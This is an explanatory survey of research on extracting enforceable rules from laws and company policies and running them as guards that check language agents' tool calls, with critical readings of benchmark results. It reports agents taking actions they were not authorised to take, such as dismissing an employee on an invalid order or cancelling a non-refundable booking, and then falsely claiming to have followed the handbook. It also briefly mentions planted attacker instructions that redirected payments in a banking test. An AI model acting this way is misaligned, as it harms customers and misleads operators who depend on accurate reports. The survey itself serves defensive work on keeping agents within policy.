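# Extracting enforceable rules for language agents from regulations and platform policies

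## What policy-to-rule systems do and what they start from

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling software functions, known as tools. An airline's support agent might have tools for looking up a reservation, searching flights, changing a booking and cancelling it. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short request containing the function's name and its arguments, such as a reservation number. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Many calls only read data, but some, called state-changing calls, alter it, and a mistaken one can cancel somebody's flight.

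Organisations already have written rules for staff who hold this kind of power. Policy documents are all such texts, including laws, industry standards, company handbooks and terms of use, and a clause is one passage that requires, forbids or permits something. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents, includes a policy of a few dozen clauses for a fictional airline. The agent must list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. Free baggage depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin. One clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and a few lines later the policy warns that the software behind the tools does not check these conditions, so the agent has to.

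Policy-to-rule systems move that check out of the agent. A language model reads the policy document and produces rules, which are machine-readable statements that other software tests before or while the agent acts.

### Why the prompt is not enough

The usual alternative is to paste the document into the prompt, the text that the model reads before the conversation starts, and tell it to comply. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) call this a "best-effort" strategy in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. It has some effect, since the share of airline tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fell from 33.2% to 10.8% when Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt. In a retail setting, where the rules are closer to common sense, the same model lost only 4.4 points, so it had probably been getting most of those tasks right without relying on the policy.

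Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the failures persist. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long company handbooks, includes a case in which only two named people may authorise a dismissal. A vice president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee at once. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access and announced the departure on Slack. In nearly all failed runs across the benchmark, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

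Whether an agent follows a policy can also vary by chance from run to run. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to model providers, describes an example on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard. A customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking that cannot be cancelled under the policy. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

Many tools don't stop such a call, because they run any request with well-formed arguments. The operator may then see a polite transcript and a satisfied customer while the database is wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of the observed failures in the airline tasks it examines were silent in this way. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke the airline clauses they had encoded.

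Sometimes a model cannot tell that an action would break a policy because the relevant information is missing from its prompt. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a staffing document that the personnel department has temporarily stored in a shared folder. Only personnel staff and managers may see it, but that restriction is recorded in another system and is not included in the prompt. An agent can therefore violate the restriction by sharing the document in response to a request that looks harmless. A check with access to the permission records could prevent this, but better instructions would not.

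*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce policy outside it. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to reliably turn a prose policy into a formal one.

### One sentence, from handbook to guard

Yu and colleagues trace the basic economy sentence through their own system, and its path shows the stages that most of these pipelines share.

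First, a conventional program splits the policy document into clauses and records which section each came from. No language model is involved yet.

A language model then reads the clause and proposes a rule. The core of a rule is a predicate, a named condition that is true or false at a given moment. Here the predicate is `cabin_is_basic_economy`. In NOMOS the model can only choose from 34 predicates that people prepared beforehand for three customer-service domains, each with a small piece of code that evaluates it. Because the model's answers vary between runs, the system runs the extraction five times and keeps what a majority of the runs agree on.

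The rule also needs a binding, which links it to the tool it governs. For this sentence, the tool is `update_reservation_flights`. NOMOS gets the binding in the same step as the rule, whereas Zwerdling and colleagues first map policy passages to tools and then generate code for each tool.

The system then checks that the candidate's predicate exists in the vocabulary and that its tool exists in the airline's software. It also checks that the tool accepts a reservation number, which the predicate needs to identify the reservation, and that no other rule for the same tool contradicts the candidate. The candidate passes, so the system stores it with the original sentence.

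A guard is a check that runs before a tool call and enforces the rules by allowing or blocking the call. Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a later flight. The agent looks up the reservation, and the guard records the cabin from the tool's reply. When the agent then tries to change the flight, the guard finds that the rule's predicate is true and blocks the call. The agent receives an error message with the rule and its clause, and must either refuse the request or find a permitted way to help. The guard takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so it would still block the call if the agent claimed the ticket was business class.

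This rule is a prohibition, which blocks a call while its predicate is true. NOMOS also has preconditions, which block a call until their predicate becomes true; the standard case is "the user has confirmed". If the fact needed to evaluate the predicate is missing, a precondition keeps blocking the call, but a prohibition lets it through. If the agent in the example had never looked up the reservation, the guard would have had no cabin on record and would have allowed the call. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

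Passing the checks shows that a rule can run, which is a much weaker property than faithfulness, where the rule means exactly what its clause means. If the same predicate were bound to `cancel_reservation`, the rule would still pass a check that compares names and arguments. But it would also stop customers from cancelling a basic economy ticket on the day they bought it, which the airline allows. This kind of error, where a rule refuses something the policy permits, is called over-blocking.

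Coverage is the share of a policy's requirements that have a corresponding rule. It is separate from faithfulness, since a pipeline could turn three clauses into three faithful rules and ignore the other forty. Measured coverage depends heavily on what counts as a requirement. Zwerdling and colleagues, for example, find three requirements in one short passage about cancellations.

### What a builder has to choose

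Policy-to-rule systems differ in where their rules come from. A law applies to many organisations and mentions none of their tools, so somebody has to work out what it means for a given function call. A handbook describes the work more directly. Some systems use neither and derive rules from the user's current task, which keeps permissions narrow but makes them depend on the user's wording. Yu and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on simulated banking tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data. Users asked it to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so the rules derived from that request could not specify the recipient either, and payments to the attacker went through.

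Rules also come in several forms. *PolicyGuard* (2026) turns the policy into a structured text checklist for each tool. Zwerdling and colleagues generate Python functions, and other groups translate clauses into logical languages that have their own analysers. ShieldAgent attaches weights to logical rules and uses probabilistic reasoning. Text is the easiest to produce and review, but something has to interpret it each time. Code can express almost anything, but it needs testing like any other code. A logical form lets a machine search for contradictions between rules, provided the translation into logic was right.

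The choice of form is tied to whether a language model still makes decisions at run time, while the agent is serving a customer. Policy-to-rule work began with *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which used a second language model at run time to check the working agent. This second model received the safety requirements in plain text and a log of what the agent had been asked and proposed to do. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned the plan into a short program, using a supplied set of functions and a few worked examples from memory. Running the program produced a verdict of allow or deny, with reasons.

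Xiang and colleagues tested it on 316 questions to a hospital database, where physicians, nurses and administrators may see different tables, and on 200 web tasks with rules such as no car rental without a driving licence. With GPT-4 as the second model, 98.7% of the verdicts were right on the hospital data and 90.0% on the web tasks. Asking GPT-4 for a verdict directly, with no code, gave 97.5% and 82.5%. On the hospital data, the code improved the verdicts less than it improved the identification of exactly which tables were off limits, which was right for 97.5% of forbidden requests with code and 67.9% without. With the access rules written into its own prompt instead, the hospital agent caught most forbidden requests but correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted ones.

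GuardAgent writes new checking code for every request and can misread the requirement each time. Most later systems extract the rules once, in advance, so that people can inspect them, but some still leave the final judgement to a model. In PolicyGuard, for example, a verifier model reads the conversation and the checklist before each state-changing call. In one run, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, but the booking system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. In another task, it required the agent to formally offer travel insurance to a customer who had already declined it.

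A guard with no model in it avoids these errors and runs in microseconds, but it can only check conditions that someone has put in testable form. The airline's policy also prohibits the agent from giving subjective recommendations. Giving one involves no tool call that a guard could intercept, and both Zwerdling and colleagues and Yu and colleagues exclude clauses about what an agent may say.

### Precision, recall and F1

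To find out how good an extraction is, researchers compare it with a gold set, meaning rules or labels that people have written. Suppose the gold set for a policy has 20 rules. A pipeline produces 16, of which 12 match a gold rule. Precision is the share of the output that is right, 12/16 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the gold set that the pipeline found, 12/20 or 0.60. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

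F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

A second pipeline that produced 25 rules, 15 of them right, would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and the same F1 as the first. It would leave five requirements unguarded instead of eight, but it would also produce ten spurious rules, some of which may block legitimate work. Zwerdling and colleagues consider recall more important when an expert reviews the output, because deleting a wrong rule is easier than noticing a missing one.

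The meaning of a score also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Zwerdling and colleagues apply these measures to passages, checking whether the pipeline found the sentences that bear on a given tool. A high score does not show whether the code written from those sentences is correct.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Other experiments test the guarded agent's behavior instead of the rules, and most of them use τ-bench or its successor. A τ-bench task has an agent with tools and a written policy, a database, and a customer played by another language model, which follows instructions that the agent cannot see. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only the return or the exchange is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. Yao and colleagues revised these instructions until the policy and the customer's wishes together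 allowed only one outcome, so scoring is mechanical. The final database must be identical to the expected one, and the agent's messages must contain any required information, such as the amount of a refund. The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Since a company needs an agent that gets the same request right every time, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

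C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n; averaging over tasks gives the score. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6 and pass^4 is zero. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it rises with k.) GPT-4o scored 61.2% on retail for pass^1 and below 25% for pass^8.

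*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and must, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent asks. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Its telecom score rose by 18 points when it controlled the phone itself, so a good part of the difficulty there is in guiding the customer rather than following the policy.

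These benchmarks have known faults. Barres and colleagues had people read the conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of the airline ones, and 13% had an error serious enough to make the task impossible. Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports problems in the answer key or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the series, released *𝜏³-Bench*, which corrects many tasks and adds new domains. The best airline score in OpenRouter's own runs was 80.0% as of November 2026, but scores from different studies are hard to compare because changing the model that plays the customer shifts all the scores.

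A more basic difficulty for work on policy enforcement is that an agent can pass a task while breaking the policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation leaves the database in the same state as one that asked. OpenRouter points out that on refusal tasks, where the right outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that turns every customer away gets full marks.

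Automated judges are not yet good at telling from a transcript whether an agent complied with policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators with human labels on τ²-bench runs. On policy compliance, their weighted agreement with people was between 0.595 and 0.672, while calling every run compliant would have scored 0.688. The study proposes converting each policy clause into a predicate and testing it against the individual events of a run, so measuring compliance requires the same translation from prose to rules as enforcing it.

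## Extracting structured rules from laws and standards

Laws are usually less specific to a company's tools than its own handbook is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets duties for companies that build or use many kinds of AI systems. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for such documents called Policy→Tests (P2T). The pipeline produces one structured record per requirement, which engineers can turn into guards or test prompts.

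They ran it on four documents: Articles 8–15 of the AI Act, which set requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk; the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST; the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information; and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

### From paragraph to rule

P2T first strips out boilerplate and cuts the document into chunks, keeping the section header and citation with each one. Datla and colleagues tried three chunk sizes. With single sentences, the model produced few duplicate rules, but the rules were incomplete whenever a qualifier was in a neighbouring sentence. Adding the neighbouring sentences to each chunk made some of the rules complete, but the chunks then overlapped and the model repeated rules. They report that whole paragraphs worked best, but give no numbers for the comparison.

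The next step, clause mining, is optional and uses ordinary code. It looks for words of obligation, named parties, deadlines, thresholds, exceptions and cross-references, and gives less weight to definitions. This reduces the text the language model has to process, but it can miss a duty that has no signal word or is spread across several bullet points.

A language model then fills in a fixed form for each clause. The form records where the rule came from, whom and what it covers, the hazard, the conditions and exceptions, the requirement, and the evidence that would show compliance. The model chooses the parties and the kinds of evidence from set lists, but writes the hazard, conditions, exceptions and requirement as free text. Somebody therefore still has to write the code that checks each requirement, although the paper's title refers to executable governance. The form printed in the appendix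 also has no fields for conditions or exceptions and allows no extra fields, even though the paper describes and scores both.

Another model call reviews the record for problems such as an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, or a requirement that conflicts with its own exceptions. If it finds any, a repair call makes the smallest edit that will fix them. Users can also turn on further checks. One uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, to find two rules with overlapping scope where one requires a predicate and the other forbids it. Requirements are free text, so this check depends on first establishing that two phrases name the same predicate. According to its introduction, the paper will examine how much the solver check matters, but the published experiments do not include it.

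P2T then removes duplicate rules, first by comparing their fields and then by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. In two optional final steps, a model classifies each rule as testable or not and writes example prompts for some of the testable ones.

Datla and colleagues use Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which concerns tests for bias, to show how P2T removes duplicate rules. To find out whether a system discriminates, its provider (the company that develops it) may need data on health, ethnicity or other sensitive matters. From point (a), the model wrote a rule that providers must verify and document that other data would not suffice. From point (f), it wrote that they must record why they needed the sensitive data and why alternatives would not work. P2T treated these rules as one obligation and merged them.

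The legal text doesn't support the merger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the provisions to Article 4a with the same conditions. Point (a) requires that other data cannot do the job, and point (f) requires the records to include the reasons. A provider could record a bad reason or fail to record a good one. Point (a) does not mention documentation, so the model had already made the two rules more alike before P2T compared them.

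Both points are also conditions on a permission. Providers "may exceptionally process" sensitive data if they meet all six conditions in the list, so neither point applies to a provider that never processes such data. But the extracted rules, as quoted in the paper, impose duties on providers in general. A checker that applied them literally would report violations by companies that had nothing to document.

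### Why so few legal rules fit a guard

Datla and colleagues published these counts for each document:

| Document | Candidate passages | Rules extracted | Unique rules | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 21 | 63 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST framework | 60 | 122 | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 56 | 94 | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft standard | 88 | 196 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
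| Total, as published | 276 | 522 | 427 | 58.8% | 50 |

The unique rules listed for the four documents add up to 385, which is 42 fewer than the reported total. The paper's annotation figures include a fifth set of 42 rules, so the totals probably include a document missing from the table.

"Testable" has a broad meaning here. The model applies the label if there is an objective way to pass or fail the rule, and the evidence may come from logs, configuration files, code repositories or a signed statement. An auditor could use many of these rules. A guard has to decide within moments, from what the agent has received and is about to do, so the last column is a better indication of how many rules it could use. Only 45 of the 385 rules qualify, 31 of them from HIPAA. (The count may be somewhat low for this purpose, since a guard could also consult access records, and the paper does not break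 down the other kinds of evidence.)

The AI Act's zero makes sense given what Articles 8–15 regulate. Article 10 requires the data sets used to train and test a high-risk system to meet quality criteria, and Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. A provider's staff meet or breach these duties long before an agent handles its first request, and no single tool call could violate them. HIPAA's Privacy Rule, by contrast, governs particular uses and disclosures of a patient's information. An agent makes such a disclosure whenever it answers a question about a patient or sends someone a record.

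In *Lost in EU Regulation?*, Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025) distinguish obligations for somebody to do something, such as keep a record, from obligations for a thing to have some quality, such as Article 14's requirement that human oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks". This distinction also helps explain the low share of testable rules. The Article 14 sentence does not name the person responsible, and it does not define "commensurate", which a pass-or-fail test would need.

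Other parts of the AI Act might produce more usable rules. For example, since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned using AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A guard could recognize at least some requests for such images by their wording. ShieldAgent also draws on the AI Act, alongside other policy documents.

### How well the rules match human ones

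To build the gold set, two annotators labeled each passage independently and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues measured agreement with statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.76 on whether the rule was testable, but only 0.64 on the hazard and 0.63 on who had to comply. The paper reports no agreement figure for requirements, conditions or exceptions, so it is unclear how closely two people would agree on the parts that a guard enforces.

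The pipeline's scores against this gold set are averages over two runs:

| Document | Gold passages | Passages with a predicted rule | Coverage | Passage F1 | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 11.0 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 24.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 34.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 54.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

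Coverage here is the share of gold passages for which P2T produced at least one rule, regardless of the rule's content. Field similarity compares the content. For the parties, the type of data and the context, one shared item is enough for a full score. A language model rates the similarity of the other fields from 0 to 1.

According to the abstract, the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines" at both the passage and rule levels. The passage scores give this claim some support, but the field similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 does not. Passages that P2T missed may explain part of the low similarity, if they were scored as zero. Dividing by coverage to correct for this raises the range only to about 0.34–0.44.

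The low figure may still understate how well the pipeline extracts rules. In a separate experiment on the pipeline's components, Datla and colleagues published scores for five of the eight fields. With GPT-5-mini as the extractor, the overall similarity they reported is lower than the average across all eight fields would be even if the other three scored zero. The requirement field scored between 0.50 and 0.56 with GPT-5-mini and between 0.27 and 0.40 with GPT-4o-mini, so even its best score was far from a close match.

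The passage scores have a problem of their own. For the AI Act, recall should equal the coverage of 0.55, because the paper defines a match the same way for both. Even with perfect precision, F1 could then be no higher than

2 × 1 × 0.55 / (1 + 0.55) ≈ 0.71

and the paper reports 0.79. All three GPT-5-mini results in the component experiment also exceed their ceilings, so Datla and colleagues probably counted matches differently for the two measures. An F1 of 0.79 needs a recall of at least 0.65. The paper also has a column for accuracy in labelling rules as testable, but its values and error margins are identical to those for coverage in every row, so it adds no information.

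A bigger worry is that the gold set may not be independent of the pipeline. It contains 51, 117, 77 and 140 rules for the four documents, exactly the numbers of unique rules that P2T produced. Annotators who divided the texts into requirements on their own would be unlikely to match all four totals. The annotators may have started from the pipeline's output, or the paper may give the wrong counts. Datla and colleagues also describe the reviewers as working from clauses that the pipeline had already selected. If so, any duty that clause mining overlooked would also be absent from the gold set, and the coverage score would not count the omission.

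The component experiment started with a single extraction prompt and added the other steps in turn. With GPT-5-mini, review and repair raised coverage from 0.93 to 0.94 and overall field similarity from 0.36 to 0.39. Removing duplicates then lowered coverage to 0.89 and similarity back to 0.36. The complete sequence therefore did no better than the prompt alone on these two measures, though it identified the responsible party more often. With GPT-4o-mini, review and repair lowered coverage from 0.89 to 0.80 and the similarity of the requirements from 0.40 to 0.27, so a weak model can evidently damage rules when asked to repair them. The paper nevertheless states that review and repair improved coverage for both models.

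### The HIPAA trial

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change what an assistant does. They chose three HIPAA rules that a program could check from inputs and outputs. One limited the use of health information to permitted purposes, another prohibited the use of genetic information in insurance underwriting, and the third required the assistant to disclose when somebody had paid for marketing. They encoded the rules in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can check a model's reply before the user sees it, and compared the assistant with and without these guardrails.

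The test had 60 prompts: 20 ordinary ones, 20 that disguised a forbidden request and 20 that built one up from parts. A language model judged the replies. Overall, the unguarded assistant broke the rules in 34% of cases and the guarded one in 5%. The rate fell from 58% to 8% on disguised requests and from 42% to 6% on requests built up from parts.

These percentages don't fit the stated design of 20 prompts per group. Every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but some, such as 58% and 2% (the unguarded rate on ordinary prompts), are not. All the rates, including the overall ones, would fit groups of 50.

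The drop is large enough that this discrepancy probably doesn't change its direction, but the trial supports only a narrow conclusion. The judge scored each reply against the extracted rule, not against HIPAA itself, so a rule that misstated the law could still have produced a good result. Datla and colleagues did not report how often the guard blocked acceptable replies, which matters because an assistant that refused everything would have had no violations. The trial also tested only text checks, with no tool calls, and used three of the 31 HIPAA rules that P2T had marked as suitable for input and output checks.

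### Clauses that resist extraction

Datla and colleagues list recurring errors but don't say how often each occurred. The model softened or dropped qualifiers. It assigned duties to the wrong party when the relevant words were elsewhere in the document or behind a cross-reference. It also had trouble with unclear timing, negations, nested exceptions, clauses that bind several parties, and conditions that the passage only implied. The fixed form could blur the distinction between "may", "should" and "shall", which ordinarily mark a permission, a recommendation and a duty. This seems to have happened with Article 10(5), where a conditional permission became two duties.

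The new ban on intimate images shows how a law can spread one rule over several paragraphs. The first paragraph of Article 5 prohibits selling or using a system that makes such images. A later paragraph limits the ban on selling to systems intended to make them and systems where they are a foreseeable outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Another excludes edits that do not increase what a picture exposes. If P2T gave its model only the first paragraph, the resulting rule would prohibit much more than the law does.

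Dal Pont and colleagues handle this better because they give the model the whole article and any paragraphs of the same law that the sentence cites. Their study, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), covers the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms. Conventional code finds sentences with words such as "shall" or "must", and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B then classifies them by whether they impose a duty.

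That decision matters because "shall" has several uses in EU law. One provision of the AI Act uses it to specify how a term should be understood, and one in the DSA uses it to make a national authority responsible for supervision. The model classified 95 of the AI Act's 729 candidate sentences as something other than a duty or prohibition. A pipeline that treated every "shall" as an obligation would have produced dozens of false rules from this one law.

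For each real duty, the model identifies who must comply, what they must do or bring about, what the duty applies to, the standard to meet, the conditions that trigger it, and who benefits. The model must also label each answer with its source: the sentence, the surrounding text, a cited passage or the model's background knowledge. In early tests, Dal Pont and colleagues found that this requirement reduced invented answers. The labels would also let a reviewer find the parts of a rule that have no basis in the text.

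Four legal experts checked a random sample of 30 sentences from each law, with two experts checking each sentence. They accepted 84% of the classifications. For the AI Act, the model identified the right party more than 99% of the time and the right conditions 89% of the time. For the GDPR, it identified the right party 74% of the time and the right conditions 45% of the time. Dal Pont and colleagues had written their prompts around the AI Act, which probably explains some of the difference.

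The 45% mostly reflects disagreement between the experts. Dal Pont and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its two reviewers disagreed, and on the GDPR's conditions the reviewers agreed only 48% of the time. When they did agree, they nearly always accepted the model's answer. The researchers suggest that their definition of a condition may have been too broad. The sample was also small, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 62%.

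These results look far better than P2T's field similarity for the same AI Act, but the experts judged whether an answer was acceptable, while P2T's score measures how closely an answer resembles one written in advance. Dal Pont and colleagues did not measure how many duties the pipeline missed. They also left out deadlines as a separate element and the "and" and "or" that connect conditions, both of which a guard would need. For example, a rule that joined the six conditions on sensitive data with "or" would allow a provider to process the data after meeting just one.

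Some legal provisions support more than one rule. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading language models turn each of ten EU provisions into a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to one legal result. They then used a solver to find cases where two trees differed. Even trees with mostly matching structures gave different answers on many cases. The models divided evenly on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided. Running the extraction several times and keeping the majority answer, as NOMOS does, would not settle such a question. Somebody with authority in the organisation has to choose an interpretation and ideally record it with the rule.

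### When the law changes

The AI Act's high-risk duties, including all of Articles 8–15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment (the National Law Review's examples), and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

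P2T's 51 AI Act rules, if loaded into a compliance tool in 2025, would now be out of date. Most of them concern duties that do not yet apply, and the set lacks the ban on intimate images, which now applies. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a set of workshop slides on turning the same articles into automated checks, still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk provisions take full effect.

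P2T records a document name, a citation and a passage identifier for each rule, but no date or version of the text. *RegExtract* (2026), a benchmark built on regulations for the persistent industrial chemicals known as PFAS, requires models to extract a date. A single date would not be enough for the AI Act, because when a duty starts depends on the kind of high-risk system, and a system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A rule's starting date therefore needs to be stored as a condition that software can evaluate for each system.

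Running the extraction again is cheap. According to Datla and colleagues, extracting rules from the AI Act articles costs about $3.50 and takes roughly an hour of computing, while an experienced person needs four to seven hours to write them by hand. But a language model may word the same rule differently the second time, so somebody has to match the new rules to the old ones to see what has changed. Comparing the wording of individual clauses could miss important changes. The conditions in the old Article 10(5) kept their substance when they moved to Article 4a, but they now cover organisations that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, apply beyond high-risk systems, and are not affected by the postponement.

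## Attaching policy clauses to tools and generating guard code

Nearly all of an airline's cancellation rules apply to a single tool, unlike the duties in the AI Act. ToolGuard, a system that Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM Research, relies on this link between rules and tools. It uses a language model to write a Python guard for each tool from a policy document, a technical description of the tools and the structure of the company's data. The model writes the guards once, in advance, and the guards themselves contain no language model.

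### From a cancellation policy to a tested guard

Zwerdling and colleagues explain the process with a passage from τ-bench's airline policy. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers with economy or basic economy tickets may cancel only if they bought travel insurance and it covers their reason. Customers with business class tickets may always cancel. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation.

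The model starts with one tool, here `cancel_reservation`, and lists the requirements that apply to it. It gives each one a name and a description, and copies the supporting sentences from the policy to make invented requirements less likely. It then rereads the policy for requirements it missed. After that, it splits compound requirements, especially where "or" joins several conditions, and merges duplicates.

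Next, the model assesses whether a guard could check each requirement before the call, using the call's arguments, the conversation so far or other tools that only read data. It sets aside any requirement that fails this test and records the reason for a human reviewer.

The model writes short examples of compliance and violation for the remaining requirements. In one example of compliance, a customer cancels an economy booking made 18 hours ago. In one example of a violation, a regular customer without insurance tries to cancel an economy booking 36 hours after making it. In another, the agent cancels a booking without asking for confirmation.

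Ordinary code then generates a skeleton with the data types, the tools' signatures and an empty function for each guard. The airline's skeleton is more than 800 lines long. The model turns each example into a test, and has to invent what other tools would return. For the 36-hour case, the invented booking must have no insurance and a flight the airline hasn't cancelled, although the example doesn't include the flight's status.

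Only now does the model write the guard itself. A type checker and the tests run on the code, and the model rewrites it in response to any errors until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. For the cancellation passage, the guard has to reproduce this logic:

allow = confirmed AND (booked within 24 hours OR airline cancelled OR business class OR insurance covers the reason)

Each requirement becomes a separate function, and the call goes ahead only if every function allows it. Splitting the policy in the wrong place can therefore block a permitted action. Suppose the model wrote one function for the 24-hour condition and another for the insurance condition. A customer who cancelled after two hours without insurance would satisfy the first but not the second, so the guard would block a permitted cancellation. Zwerdling and colleagues count these conditions as separate requirements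 in their explanation, but in their sample output the model keeps them together under the name "Flexible Cancellation Policy".

The tests also have a weakness, because they come from the same reading of the policy as the guard. If the model misunderstood a clause when it wrote the examples, only a guard with the same mistake will pass.

### How accurate the mapping and the code are

To measure the first half of the process, one researcher manually listed the policy sentences relevant to each of the airline's 14 tools, and two others reviewed the list. Against this gold set, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4.1-mini reached the same F1 with a recall of 0.83, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 57% of the relevant sentences. At GPT-4o's recall, nearly a quarter of the sentences relevant to a tool never reach the step that writes its guard.

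The airline policy is short, and most of it concerns the tools. To imitate a longer handbook, Zwerdling and colleagues appended retail policies from another benchmark, and GPT-4o's F1 fell to 0.65. When they instead added irrelevant airline rules they had written, it fell to 0.67. Some of the loss came from the order of the text, since F1 was higher, at 0.71 and 0.73, when the relevant policy came last.

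For the second half, the researchers wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data, with 25 permitted calls and 36 forbidden ones. Working from the hand-made mapping, GPT-4.1 wrote guards that passed 82% of the tests, averaged over the tools, while GPT-4o's guards passed 31%. When GPT-4.1 worked from GPT-4o's automatic mapping instead, its guards passed 75%. Its worst guard passed 54% with either mapping.

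Permitted calls failed more often than forbidden ones. Zwerdling and colleagues inspected the failures and found that the model had often invented code that kept the guard from finishing. Such a guard can look strict in testing, but a customer with a valid request would get an error.

### What the guards did for agents

Zwerdling and colleagues then tested the guards on the 22 airline tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids. An agent attempted each task ten times. With the policy only in its prompt, it had a pass^1 of 0.450 and a pass^10 of 0.227. With automatically generated guards, these rose to 0.685 and 0.500, so the agent got eleven tasks right in all ten attempts, up from five.

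Reminding the agent of the policy helped much less. Neither showing it the whole document again before each action nor showing it the hand-made list of requirements for the tool raised pass^10 above 0.273 (six tasks).

These figures come from the July 2025 version of the paper. Zwerdling and colleagues revised it that October and still called the results preliminary in the abstract. The paper appeared in November in the industry track of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

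The guards raised 217 alerts in 100 of the 220 attempts. Zwerdling and colleagues warn that an unnecessary alert can do as much harm as a missing one, but they don't report how many of the 217 were unnecessary. Their tasks also rarely reveal when a guard blocks too much, because the right outcome is usually a refusal. They tested only one policy, with one set of tools.

In *PolicyGuard*, researchers at the Korean university KAIST reran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, using newer agents, a human-checked mapping, and guard code from GPT 5.4. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts with no guard, with ToolGuard, and with the researchers' own system, also called PolicyGuard.

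| Agent | Guard | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Tasks needing a change (of 26) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 24 |
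| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 30 |

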